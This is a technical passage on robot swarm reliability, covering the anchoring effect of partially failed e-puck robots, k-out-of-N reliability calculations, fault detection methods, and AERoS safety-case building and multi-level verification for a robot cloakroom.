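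An e-puck that fails completely does not flash, so the others avoid it as they would a box. If its motors fail but its lights still work (a partial failure), it still counts towards its neighbours' estimates of the swarm's centre. Whenever the neighbours have gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, they turn towards this estimated centre, which the stuck robot has pulled backwards. The swarm gets away only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull.

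Bjerknes and Winfield measured the "self-repair time", which runs from the failure until the last robot in the moving group escapes the failed robot's influence. They did ten runs for each case.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to move past a robot that causes no delay) | 328 | 174 |
| One dead robot | 387 | 132 |
| Two dead robots | 453 | 172 |
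| One robot with failed motors and working signals | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with failed motors and working signals | 1,279 | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the variation between runs, while one anchoring robot delayed it by about nine minutes. Ten runs are enough to separate the two kinds of failure, since the 95% range for the true mean is roughly 290 to 480 seconds with one dead robot and 580 to 1,180 seconds with one anchoring robot. Ten runs are too few to say much about two anchoring robots, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88%.

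Even in those six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind. A healthy robot stranded next to an anchoring one receives only that robot's flashes, so it treats that robot as the centre of the swarm and keeps circling it.

### Why more robots can mean less reliability

The simplest reliability model counts a swarm as working as long as at least one robot works. Bjerknes and Winfield took a mean time to failure of eight hours from a two-year study of 13 robots by three manufacturers. At that rate, a robot has about a 19% chance of failing within 100 minutes, and the chance that ten independent robots all fail in that time is about one in 18 million. But a single e-puck cannot find the beacon, so this figure is irrelevant to the task.

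A k-out-of-N model instead requires at least k of the N robots to be working. If M is the mean time to failure and robots fail at a constant rate, each one is still working after time t with probability

r = e^(−t/M).

If they also fail independently, the probability that exactly i of them are working is C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N−i), where C(N, i) is the number of ways of choosing i robots from N. Adding up the acceptable cases gives the reliability of the swarm:

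R = Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N−i), for i from k to N.

Five robots are enough to move towards the beacon. If k were therefore 5, ten robots would have a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. Adding robots would make the swarm more reliable, because it would still need only five.

The experiments ruled this out for partial failures. The swarm broke down in four runs out of ten when two robots anchored it, even though eight healthy ones remained. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore set k at 0.9N, meaning the swarm copes if no more than a tenth of its robots fail before it escapes the failed ones. The relevant period is the self-repair time, which they argued gets longer as the swarm grows.

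Their argument has three steps. A larger swarm of this kind moves more slowly, with a speed of C/√N, where C is a constant. It is also wider, with a diameter of D√N, where D is another constant. A robot can fail anywhere in the group, so on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave the robot behind. Dividing distance by speed gives

self-repair time = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) × N.

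The time is proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one anchoring robot, so D/2C is 87.9 seconds.

For 20 robots, the self-repair time is 87.9 × 20 = 1,758 seconds, and eight hours is 28,800 seconds. Each robot survives the period with probability r = e^(−1,758/28,800) = 0.9408, so it fails with probability 0.0592. At least 18 must survive, which allows three cases:

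- no failures: 0.9408²⁰ = 0.295
- one failure: 20 × 0.9408¹⁹ × 0.0592 = 0.371
- two failures: 190 × 0.9408¹⁸ × 0.0592² = 0.222

The total is 0.888. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Robots | Self-repair time (s) | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1,758 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 3,516 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

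Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate. But it also doubles both the number of robots that might fail and the time in which they might do so, so the expected number of failures roughly quadruples. Expected failures exceed the number the swarm can tolerate once it has about 35 robots.

The comparison is slightly unfair to large swarms because it covers 15 minutes for ten robots and almost an hour for forty. Over a full hour, if each repair period starts with a complete swarm, the reliabilities are about 0.87, 0.78 and 0.50, which is a smaller decline.

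### Where the calculation could be wrong

Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that the true reliability at a given size could be higher or lower than their model suggested. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Assumption | Reliability of 40 robots | Size at which expected failures overtake tolerated ones |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.51 | 35 |
| The swarm tolerates 20% failed robots instead of 10% | 0.97 | 73 |
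| Only half of all failures create an anchor, and the rest are harmless | 0.91 | 69 |
| Large swarms move as fast as a swarm of ten | 0.91 | 119 |
| Self-repair takes 879 seconds at every size | 0.99 | None |

The model's results depend heavily on the threshold k, and the evidence for k comes only from swarms of ten. Reliability also jumps at certain swarm sizes because only whole robots can be counted. A swarm of 19 can lose only one robot without exceeding 10%, which gives it a reliability of 0.71. Adding one robot lets the swarm lose two and raises its reliability to 0.89. The model is therefore not a precise forecast for a particular swarm.

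The failure rate is probably pessimistic, because the eight-hour figure covers failures in general but the model treats every failure as the worst kind. It may also be optimistic, since Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that the design of the battery connector made their e-pucks fail more often than that.

The robots' failures may also not be independent, because every robot has the same weak connector. If a bump or a warm room loosens several at once, the swarm may exceed its limit much sooner than the formula predicts. Such common-cause failures are a larger problem in fleets of driverless taxis.

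The last row of the table shows that if self-repair took the same time at every size, larger swarms would be more reliable, as people had assumed. The conclusion that they are less reliable therefore depends on the scaling laws for speed and diameter. These laws came from Bjerknes's separate analysis of the same swarm and describe how far and how fast the group has to travel. But the swarm spent most of the 879 seconds struggling against the anchor, and the experiments with ten robots could not show whether that time increases at the same rate. A wider, slower swarm probably takes longer to escape, but the exact proportionality is a guess.

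Bjerknes and Winfield generalised from one task, arguing that the k-out-of-N model fits any task that needs several robots to interact. It does not fit tasks that one robot could finish alone, such as collecting objects. They also pointed out that one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust by default.

*Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) later reproduced the anchoring effect in a different task. It simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots, modelled on young locusts, that have no beacon and only have to settle on a common direction. When some robots were stuck in place, healthy ones clustered around them, and for a given percentage of stuck robots, larger swarms seemed to lose their common direction more easily. In both swarms, robots are attracted to their neighbours without checking whether those neighbours can move. This shared feature probably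 predicts which other swarms are at risk better than the task does.

Tests that only remove robots will miss the effect, so a test plan for a swarm also needs robots that stop moving but keep transmitting. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that, in three kinds of task, the remaining robots reorganised themselves and kept the main group structures after some robots had failed. The paper's term "partial robot failures" refers to the loss of part of the swarm, which is the mild case in the e-puck experiments.

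### Making a broken robot harmless

The simplest design response is to have an anchoring robot switch off its signals when it detects that it cannot move, so that the others treat it as an obstacle, as they would a dead robot. If self-repair then took 387 seconds for ten robots instead of 879, the model's reliability for 40 robots would rise from 0.51 to 0.94, even with the same 10% limit. The expected number of failures would exceed the number tolerated at about 78 robots.

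The swarm in the 2006 analysis relied on radio links, and a robot with broken motors still helped to keep it connected. Switching off that robot's radio could therefore remove the only link between two halves of the swarm. The analysts would have to examine that hazard before the designers adopted the change.

Operators could also keep the groups small. Four separate groups of ten would each have a reliability of about 0.87 over an hour, and if one group failed, operators would lose ten robots instead of forty. This works only if robots ignore signals from other groups. Either way, the safety case should state the largest swarm that its evidence covers, just as the hospital robot's claim had to mention dry floors.

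A robot cannot always detect that it is stuck, because it may keep sending commands to motors that no longer respond. Winfield and Nembrini had suggested that neighbouring robots should identify and isolate such a robot, as an immune system isolates an infection. Bjerknes and Winfield came to consider some response of this kind essential, even for swarms of fewer than a hundred robots.

A robot that navigates by camera has difficulty recognising a stuck neighbour, because everything around it appears to move while it is moving. Shefi and colleagues solved this by making each robot pause at random intervals and watch. If a neighbour stays still throughout the pause, the robot treats it as possibly stuck and stops following it. In simulations with 10% and 20% of the robots stuck, swarms that paused kept a common direction at least as well as swarms that did not, with the largest gains at 20%.

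The pauses slow a healthy swarm. They also cause false alarms, because two healthy robots that pause together each see the other standing still. When robots avoided every suspect, the swarm broke into groups heading in different directions. Shefi and colleagues got better results by having each robot treat a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. This limits the harm from a wrong judgement.

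In *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, Cui (2026) found that misjudging which agents are faulty can do more damage than making no judgement, in simulations where faulty agents impair those around them. A faulty agent and its victims look equally bad from outside. In Cui's method, each agent produces a stress signal when its own performance drops and absorbs signals from its neighbours. High internal stress with little from outside indicates a source, and the reverse indicates a victim. Sources stay isolated, while victims can rejoin once they recover.

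With 120 agents, a quarter of them faulty, average task performance was 72% with this method, 13% with no fault detection, and 1.8% when neighbours voted on which agents were faulty. Only 28% of the agents isolated by voting were actually faulty, hardly better than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

Cui's main simulations had no sensor noise, and faulty agents declined for a short period before they began to harm others. In a test with 60 agents, removing that delay cut the share of correct isolations from 95% to 57%, and task performance from 68% to 47%. The method still beat voting and self-diagnosis, but physical robots would probably not match the results of the main simulations.

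Faults that come and go are harder still. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated formations in which position data passes from a leader down a chain of robots. Each robot prepares backup routes to the leader in advance and compares the data that arrives by each route. If most backup routes indicate a fault, the robot switches to one of them until the fault clears.

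In a formation of 20, with one faulty robot passing on data, detection accuracy rose from about 22% when faults were very rare to about 90% when they were frequent. False alarms were also most common when faults were rare. Oğuz and colleagues assumed the leader had no faults, so a safety case for such a formation would need separate evidence about the leader.

### Repairing robots before they fail

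Making failures less frequent also raises a swarm's calculated reliability. Bjerknes and Winfield found that increasing the mean time to failure from 8 to 24 hours would let a swarm of about 70 robots reach the 0.9 reliability they had calculated for 20. Better hardware can extend the time to failure, and so can maintenance, since dust and wear often degrade a robot gradually and leave time to act. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) introduced the first fault-prediction system for swarms, so that a robot at risk can reach a safe area for maintenance while it can still drive.

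In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) developed the detection method further. The method compares each robot's recent behaviour, such as its speed, turning and power use, with that of the others. It treats patterns that many robots share as normal and raises an alarm when a pattern persists in only one robot. It can also store patterns from earlier faults and recognise them sooner if they recur.

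O'Keeffe tested it on simulated swarms of 10 and 20 robots that collected objects for 15 minutes while their motors and sensors wore out at random. The swarms achieved between 70% and 97% of the performance they would have had with the best possible timing of repairs. In one version of the task, typically no robot ran out of power away from base. In the other, a few did, partly because robots sometimes had to stand still, and motor wear doesn't show in a stationary robot.

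O'Keeffe argues in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) that waiting for gradual faults to become failures is inefficient and, in various settings, unsustainable. Robots that break down in the field can also obstruct the others, and Oğuz and colleagues note that the swarm's redundancy can make this obstruction worse.

In O'Keeffe's 2024 tests with ten robots, the detection method worked well when up to five were wearing out together. With six or more, it began to treat worn behaviour as normal, so it was slower to notice worn robots and sometimes flagged healthy ones as faulty. Robots that enter service on the same day and work on the same dusty floor are likely to wear out together. A swarm that detects faults by comparing its robots with each other therefore also needs a fixed standard, such as a record of how a new robot behaves.

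## Building a safety case for a robot cloakroom

The swarms described so far worked in laboratories or simulations. Researchers at the University of Bristol have studied one that would work among the public, running a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. The robots would collect visitors' jackets in small box-like containers, store them and bring them back. In *AERoS* (assurance of emergent behaviour in autonomous robotic swarms), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this cloakroom to develop a process for building a swarm's safety case.

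Each robot can carry cameras and laser distance sensors, and it receives the approximate position or current state of nearby robots over Bluetooth. No robot has information about the whole room. An operator sets the number of robots and their maximum speed. The group's behaviour emerges as the robots encounter each other, the boxes and people.

### A process from machine learning

AERoS adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance for machine-learning components, which developers train on examples instead of programming step by step. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, in 2021. Trained networks and swarms pose a similar problem for a safety case. No programmer writes the rule by which a network recognises a stop sign, so reviewers have no rule to inspect and need other evidence.

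AMLAS runs assurance in parallel with development, so that each development step also produces evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driverless car that must obey stop signs. Safety engineers first determine that the car must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames within 80 metres of it. Developers translate this into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure and specify images for every viable combination of conditions such as rain, fog and glare. After training the network, they hand it over for verification on images kept separate from development. Engineers then install it on the car's own computer and test it again, because the simpler software there may make it less accurate.

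AERoS keeps the six stages of AMLAS but applies them to emergence instead of learning.

### The six stages

| Stage | What goes in | What the team does | Evidence that comes out | Part of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Hazards, system safety requirements, and descriptions of the room, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Decides which safety requirements the swarm as a whole must meet | Safety requirements for the swarm | The main claim and the setting in which it holds |
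| 2. Safety requirements | The swarm's safety requirements | Turns them into measurable limits and checks these by expert review and simulation | The limits and the results of the checks | The claim that the limits are the right ones |
| 3. Data management | The limits | Specifies what the robots may know, where to test them and what to measure | A justification report, a log of assumptions and validation results | The claim that the data and tests are adequate |
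| 4. Modelling emergent behaviour | The limits, the data constraints and the test environment | Creates rules for the individual robot and tests the group | The rules, a log of design decisions and test results | The claim that the rules produce the intended behaviour |
| 5. Verification | The rules, the limits and test scenarios | Checks the swarm against each limit | A verification log | The claim that the swarm meets its limits |
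| 6. Deployment | The verified rules and the descriptions from stage 1 | Installs the rules on the robots and tests them in realistic settings | A log of expected gaps between tests and reality, and test results | The claim that the swarm still meets its limits in real use |

The requirements in stage 1 do not depend on any technology. "Keep the fire exit clear" would apply equally to a team of human attendants. In stage 2, the team turns such requirements into numbers. Abeywickrama and colleagues' examples for the cloakroom include these:

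- The swarm has fewer than one high-impact collision, meaning one at more than 0.5 metres per second, in a day of faultless operation, and fewer than two in a day with faults.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any given time. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.
- Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds.
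- Robots travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor, and at less than 0.5 within 2 metres of a trained worker.
- The swarm performs as required with up to four objects (boxes and robots together) per square metre.

Many robots in a swarm can be faulty at once, so most kinds of requirement have three versions: one for faultless operation, one for operation with an acceptable level of faults, and one for the worst acceptable case.

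Stage 3 differs most from AMLAS, which uses data mainly to train the network. In AERoS, the team specifies what each robot can sense and store, and how far it can communicate (5 metres in the cloakroom). The team also sets exact definitions for the tests. For example, a box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. Stage 3 also introduces liveness, through performance measures such as the delivery rate.

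In stage 4 of AERoS, designers can copy each robot's rules from nature, write them by hand or let a program evolve them. They then test the group and record the reasons for their choices, so reviewers can at least see how they arrived at the rules. AERoS does not supply the method for deriving these rules that swarm engineers lacked in 2005.

In stage 5, the verification method depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend physical trials or simulation for motor faults, because the physics of a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. For the limit on stationary robots, they prefer a probabilistic model, which can estimate how long robots stay in each state. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) later combined several methods to check the cloakroom's requirements.

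Abeywickrama and colleagues advise choosing the verification measurements early so that designers can plan for them, but Paterson and colleagues insist that verification stay independent of development. A swarm team can do both by telling the designers what it will measure but not which scenarios it will use.

### From a faulty robot to a blocked exit

Abeywickrama and colleagues trace hazards from the failure of one robot, through its neighbours, to the whole swarm. One of their hazards is blocked critical paths in the cloakroom, and *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) lists obstructions among the fire hazards. In a hypothetical example, half of a robot's wheels fail while it is carrying a box along the aisle to the fire exit, and it stops. Two robots behind it detect an obstacle and stop too. Neither can turn round with its box in the narrow aisle, so more robots queue behind them. Visitors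 trying to leave would find the aisle full of robots and boxes, although only one robot is faulty.

Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the real sequence may be difficult to separate into distinct events and causes. They therefore write the requirement for the last step, as a condition that the whole swarm must not reach. For example, a limit on stationary robots applies whether a robot stopped because of a broken wheel, a lost message or a crowd of visitors, so analysts do not need to list every route to the hazard.

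The 10% limit is a poor way to keep the fire exit clear, however. In a swarm of ten, a single stationary robot is exactly 10% and breaks the requirement, even if it is in an empty corner or has waited 11 seconds for a visitor to pass. In a swarm of 200, 19 robots may be stationary, and all could be in front of the exit. The rule that each robot must move every 100 seconds would not prevent this, because robots stuck in a queue could satisfy it by shuffling back and forth.

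### Writing the argument down

At the end of each stage of AERoS, the team adds that stage's evidence to a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement the argument relies on without support, and a justification gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

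An argument pattern is a diagram of this kind with blanks for the details of a particular system. For example, the main claim in the AMLAS scoping pattern is that a component, which the team names, meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. In AERoS, the six completed patterns together form the safety case. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

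A branch about the fire exit, built for illustration from the published requirements, could read as follows:

- Goal: The swarm does not obstruct the route to the fire exit.
- Context: The swarm has 50 robots and works in one named hall with a dry, smooth floor.
- Strategy: Argue separately about faultless operation, motor faults and communication faults.
- Assumption: No other condition makes robots stop in the route.
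- Sub-goal A: In faultless operation, fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any time.
- Sub-goal B: If half the robots lose the motors in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots rises by less than 10%.
- Sub-goal C: If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of stationary robots rises by less than 10%.
- Solutions: A probabilistic model supports sub-goal A, and simulations and physical trials support B and C.

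A reviewer could object that the main goal can be false even if all three sub-goals are true. Four of the 50 robots may be stationary, and four robots with boxes might block a door. The reviewer might also notice that if four robots are normally stationary, a rise of less than 10% allows no extra stationary robots, even with 25 robots driving on half their wheels. The notation's main benefit is that it makes gaps like these easier for reviewers to find and discuss. The working group stresses that using it does not establish that an argument is true.

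### Going back a stage

To address the reviewer's objection, the team would return to stage 2 and add a requirement about location, for example that no robot may stay more than 10 seconds in a marked strip in front of the exit. In stage 3, the team would have to decide how a robot with only local information recognises the strip, perhaps from a beacon on the door, and add an exit to every test environment. In stage 4, the designers would write a rule that robots leave the strip before stopping. In stage 5, the testers would disable a robot's motors inside the strip and find that it could not follow the rule.

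The team might then rely on staff to remove the robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues already require one trained person to monitor between 5 and 20 robots, so a swarm of 50 would need 3 to 10 people. But they also require that fewer than five robots ask for help at once, so a fault that stopped ten robots together would exceed what the staff are supposed to handle. After finding this, the team would have to return to stage 1 and add the staff to its description of the system.

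AMLAS has already produced a real case of this kind. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, its users encountered hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, including a correct positive result with an incompletely marked tissue map. The team then had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

### How many days of trials

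Another requirement for the cloakroom is that the number of high-impact collisions in a day's operation must rise by less than 0.1% if a tenth of the robots cannot communicate at all.

Suppose that collisions happen at random and that the healthy swarm averages λ of them per day. Testers run it for D days, then run the swarm with the communication faults for another D days. The difference between the two measured daily rates has a standard error of √(2λ/D). Even if both sets of trials produce the same number of collisions, testers can be 95% confident that the true rise is below 0.001λ only if

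1.645 × √(2λ/D) ≤ 0.001λ, so D ≥ 5.4 million / λ.

If the healthy swarm has one collision a day, roughly the most its requirement allows, each set of trials would take 5.4 million days, or almost 15,000 years. Trials of a safer swarm would take even longer, because there would be fewer collisions to count. At one collision every ten days, each set would take 54 million days.

A thousand computers, each simulating the swarm a thousand times faster than real time, could finish each set in under six days. But the result would be valid for real robots only if the simulator predicted the effect of the fault on collisions to within 0.1%, and checking that would take the same impractical number of physical trials.

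The difficulty comes almost entirely from the size of the permitted rise:

| Permitted rise in collisions | Days of trials in each condition, at one collision a day |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.4 million |
| 1% | 54,000 |
| 10% | 540 |
| 50% | 22 |

At one collision a day, a rise of 0.1% is one extra collision in 1,000 days, which probably matters little for safety. A limit of 50% or an absolute limit would be testable. By the 3/r calculation, three days without a high-impact collision would give 95% confidence that the average is below one a day, and a day and a half would be enough for the limit of two a day during faults.

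These figures treat the limits as averages. Taken literally, fewer than one collision in a day means none on any day, and a 0.1% rise on zero is still zero. No finite number of trials can show that a collision will never happen, so the team would have to decide how many days with a collision to accept. To support a limit of one day in a thousand, the trials would have to run for about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a collision.

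Testers would also need a clearer definition of a high-impact collision, because the 0.5 metres per second could refer to the speed of one robot or to the speed at which two robots approach each other. A head-on collision between two robots moving at 0.3 metres per second each would be high-impact only under the second definition.

### Robots near people

The speed limit near visitors is easier to test because every approach to a person provides a measurement, but it could slow the whole swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues' laboratory arena measures 4 metres by 4 metres. A visitor in the middle is less than 3 metres from every corner, so all the robots would have to travel at less than 0.25 metres per second.

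To apply the limits, a robot must also distinguish a visitor from a trained worker. To make this possible, the published requirements restrict the swarm to places where people carry devices that transmit their location to the robots. This was the only safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not validate in simulation, and it may be the hardest to meet at an event with thousands of visitors. A simpler design would treat every person the sensors detect as a visitor, but the robots would then move more slowly near staff.

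Another requirement might prevent the cloakroom from doing its job. When nothing is faulty, the whole swarm may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in every 1,000 seconds. If each returned jacket takes one such approach, the swarm can return about 32 an hour. It would need an hour and a half to serve 50 visitors, and almost 13 days to serve 10,000. Either a service counter that kept visitors more than 2 metres from the robots or a rule that left deliveries out of the count would solve the problem, but the published list includes neither. The team therefore has to test the safety requirements together with the delivery rate.

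People are probably more likely to be hurt by tripping over one of these robots than by being hit by one, especially in a dark or crowded room. None of the published requirements addresses tripping directly. They do limit a robot to 3 kilograms and its load to 2 kilograms. At 0.5 metres per second, a fully loaded robot has as much energy as the same weight dropped from 1.3 centimetres.

### What AERoS leaves out

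Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they give no worked example of the entire process. They provide sample requirements for the cloakroom but no complete set of evidence or finished safety case. They also want to try the process on other swarms, such as one that monitors wildfires. AMLAS has had more practical use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system and notes that the process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence. A complete example matters because some gaps, such as the missing requirement about location, may show up only when somebody tries to connect the evidence to the main claim.

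AERoS also does not cover robots that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding AMLAS for these robots, and they leave ethical and regulatory requirements for later work.

The University of York has separate guidance for complete autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. These again run in parallel with development, and the team may have to return to earlier stages. SACE covers the whole system and its main subsystems, while AMLAS covers any machine-learning components inside them.

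SACE would add two useful things to the cloakroom's safety case. The first is a detailed model of the operating environment. A model for an office robot, for example, should record what the doors are made of, because some laser sensors cannot detect translucent doors. The second is a separate part of the main argument for operation outside the intended conditions, such as during a fire alarm. AERoS has no stage devoted to this. It requires testers to be able to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency during trials, but a shutdown during a real fire could leave robots standing in the exit route. A team that followed SACE would have to plan for this and might decide that the robots should clear the route before they switch off.

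Hawkins and colleagues state that SACE focuses on an individual system. It covers how that system interacts with others, but does not explicitly cover what changes when several systems collaborate. In SACE, a hazardous scenario combines a situation with a decision by the system. The blocked aisle does not fit this form well, because each robot behind the faulty one made a reasonable decision to stop. A cloakroom team could use SACE for the individual robot and AERoS for the group, but it would have to work out for itself how the two arguments fit together.

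### Standards for robots and for groups

In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues found that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots covered individual robots but not safety properties that emerge in a swarm. ISO has since updated its main standard for industrial robots, but the new version (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine for an industrial setting and excludes service robots that the public can reach. The cloakroom would come closer to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. A revision of that standard had reached the approval phase by June 2026, and its published summary covers physical contact between people and robots but does not mention group behaviour.

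The closest existing standards are the American R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots. According to the American National Standards Institute, the second part, from 2023, includes requirements for fleets that operate as one system. The industry association A3 (2026) published the third part in April 2026. It covers users' responsibilities, including how they manage changes to the robots or their surroundings. The series is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to interact safely with the robots, and cloakroom visitors have not had this training.

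Two projects at the engineering association IEEE could eventually help. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues report in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2026) that a general guide to verifying such systems is nearing completion after six years. The *Standard for Ontology Reasoning on Multiple Robots* (2026), a project approved in June, will define shared concepts for groups of robots, but its stated scope does not include safety requirements. Also in June, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues described assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). They listed groups of robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves among the remaining challenges.

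## Verifying the cloakroom robots by model, simulation and hardware

AERoS set measurable requirements for the cloakroom but gave no finished evidence that a swarm could meet them. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, then checked five robots with a formal model, a simple simulator, a physics simulator and real hardware. The conference version, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, appeared in 2025. One requirement was that no robot may enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit. The AERoS list had no requirements of this kind about location. Robots entered the zone at every level of checking, from the formal model to the hardware.

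### Methods that check one another

The study follows the corroborative verification and validation approach that Webster, Western and colleagues developed for robots that work with people (*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, 2016). A model checker can explore every state of a formal model, but the model leaves out most of the physics. A simulator includes more of the physics but samples only some of the possible runs. Trials with real robots are the most realistic, but engineers can run the fewest of them. Engineers therefore check the same requirement with all three methods. If the results disagree, they look for a mistake in the model, the simulator, the experiment or the wording of the requirement, correct it and check again.

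Webster and colleagues tried this on BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands objects to a person assembling a table. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, touching it and pulling on it. For factory use, at least 95% of handovers had to succeed.

| Step | Successful handovers | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|
| First formal model | 100.0% | Nothing yet; the sensor error rates were guesses |
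| First simulation (100 runs) | 80% | The robot can drop the object |
| Experiment (100 handovers, 10 volunteers) | 88% | Dropping is rarer than in the simulator, but sensors miss some pulls and touches |
| Retuned simulation (500 runs) | 87.8% | The control program can crash |
| Revised formal model | 88.0% | The model now matches the experiment |

The first disagreement was useful because the formal model contained no way for the robot to drop the object, and nobody had considered this until it happened in simulation. The final agreement adds much less. When Webster and colleagues put the measured sensor error rates into the model, it still gave almost 100%. The modelled robot could keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed, whereas the team had measured errors per handover. They changed the model to allow one reading per handover, then added the measured rates of dropped objects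 and crashes. The result is simply the product of four success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

Three of these rates came from the same 100 handovers, so the model's result was almost certain to match the experiment's. The experiment alone shows that the robot misses the 95% target, since 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 94%.

The comparison also exposed a poorly written check. The requirement that the robot hand over the object whenever the person is ready passed in all 446 simulated cases that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulator's check treated a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

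### Five robots and a fire exit

The cloakroom study used DOTS robots, which are 25 centimetres across and can carry loads. *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) describes a testbed of 20 such robots in an arena with motion-capture cameras. Abeywickrama and colleagues put five robots and three carriers (the platforms that hold visitors' belongings) in a space 3.7 metres square. The robots start in a deposit area along one wall. They move at random until they find a carrier, drive underneath it, lift it, and wander until they reach the deposit area again. Each run lasts 200 seconds.

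A red zone of 0.85 by 1.85 metres covers the corner with the fire exit, and an amber buffer zone half a metre wide surrounds it. No robot may enter the red zone, and no more than one may be in the amber zone at a time. The study also adopted the AERoS limit on stationary robots, under which no robot in a swarm of five may stand still outside the delivery site for more than 10 seconds.

### A model made from recorded runs

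The formal model starts from a probabilistic state machine, which lists what a robot can be doing and the chance of switching from one activity to another. It has three working states (searching, picking up and dropping off) and an avoidance state for each of them. If Pa is the chance of having to avoid something in one timestep and Ps is the chance of finding a carrier, a searching robot

- switches to avoidance with probability Pa,
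- starts picking up with probability (1 − Pa)Ps, and
- keeps searching with probability (1 − Pa)(1 − Ps).

With invented values of 0.2 for Pa and 0.1 for Ps, these come to 20%, 8% and 72%.

Five robots with six states each have 7,776 joint states. Since the robots are identical, Abeywickrama and colleagues count only how many are in each state, a method called counting abstraction. This leaves 252 combinations. For 50 robots, it reduces about 8 × 10³⁸ joint states to 3.5 million.

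Konur, Dixon and Fisher had earlier used counting abstraction in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* for swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food. They calculated the average number of robots that would move between states at each step and rounded it to a whole number. This works well for large swarms but can miss events in small ones. If each of five robots has an 8% chance of starting to pick something up, at least one will do so 34% of the time, but the average is 0.4 robots, which rounds to zero.

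Both teams used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. One of about 55 properties in the cloakroom study was

`P=? [ F<=T "unsafe_fireexitsblocked" ]`

Here `P=?` stands for the probability to be computed, `F` means "at some point in the future", `<=T` sets a time limit, and the label marks the states in which a robot is in the red zone. Checking the property therefore gives the probability that a robot enters the red zone within T timesteps.

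The numbers in the PRISM model came from recorded simulations. The simple simulator ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 timesteps each, and Abeywickrama and colleagues sampled every fiftieth timestep, giving 200 samples per trial, one second apart. They averaged these across the trials and sorted the probability of each state into five bands of equal width. They also built a model from ten trials in the physics simulator, where they had recorded only the robots' positions. For each timestep, a model could include the band for each state and whether robots were in the red or amber zone.

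### What happened at each level

| Level | Runs | A robot in the red zone | One robot in the amber zone | More than one in the amber zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the simple simulator | 1,000 | 14 of 200 timesteps | Not given as a time | Not given as a time |
| Physics simulator (mean) | 10 | 46 s | 31 s | 11 s |
| Real robots (mean) | 5 | 73 s | 80 s | 44 s |

PRISM also produced a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks a property. The property, `A [ G !"unsafe_red" ]`, requires that no robot is ever in the red zone on any path. In the model built from the simple simulator, the property failed at timestep 11, about 11 seconds into the run.

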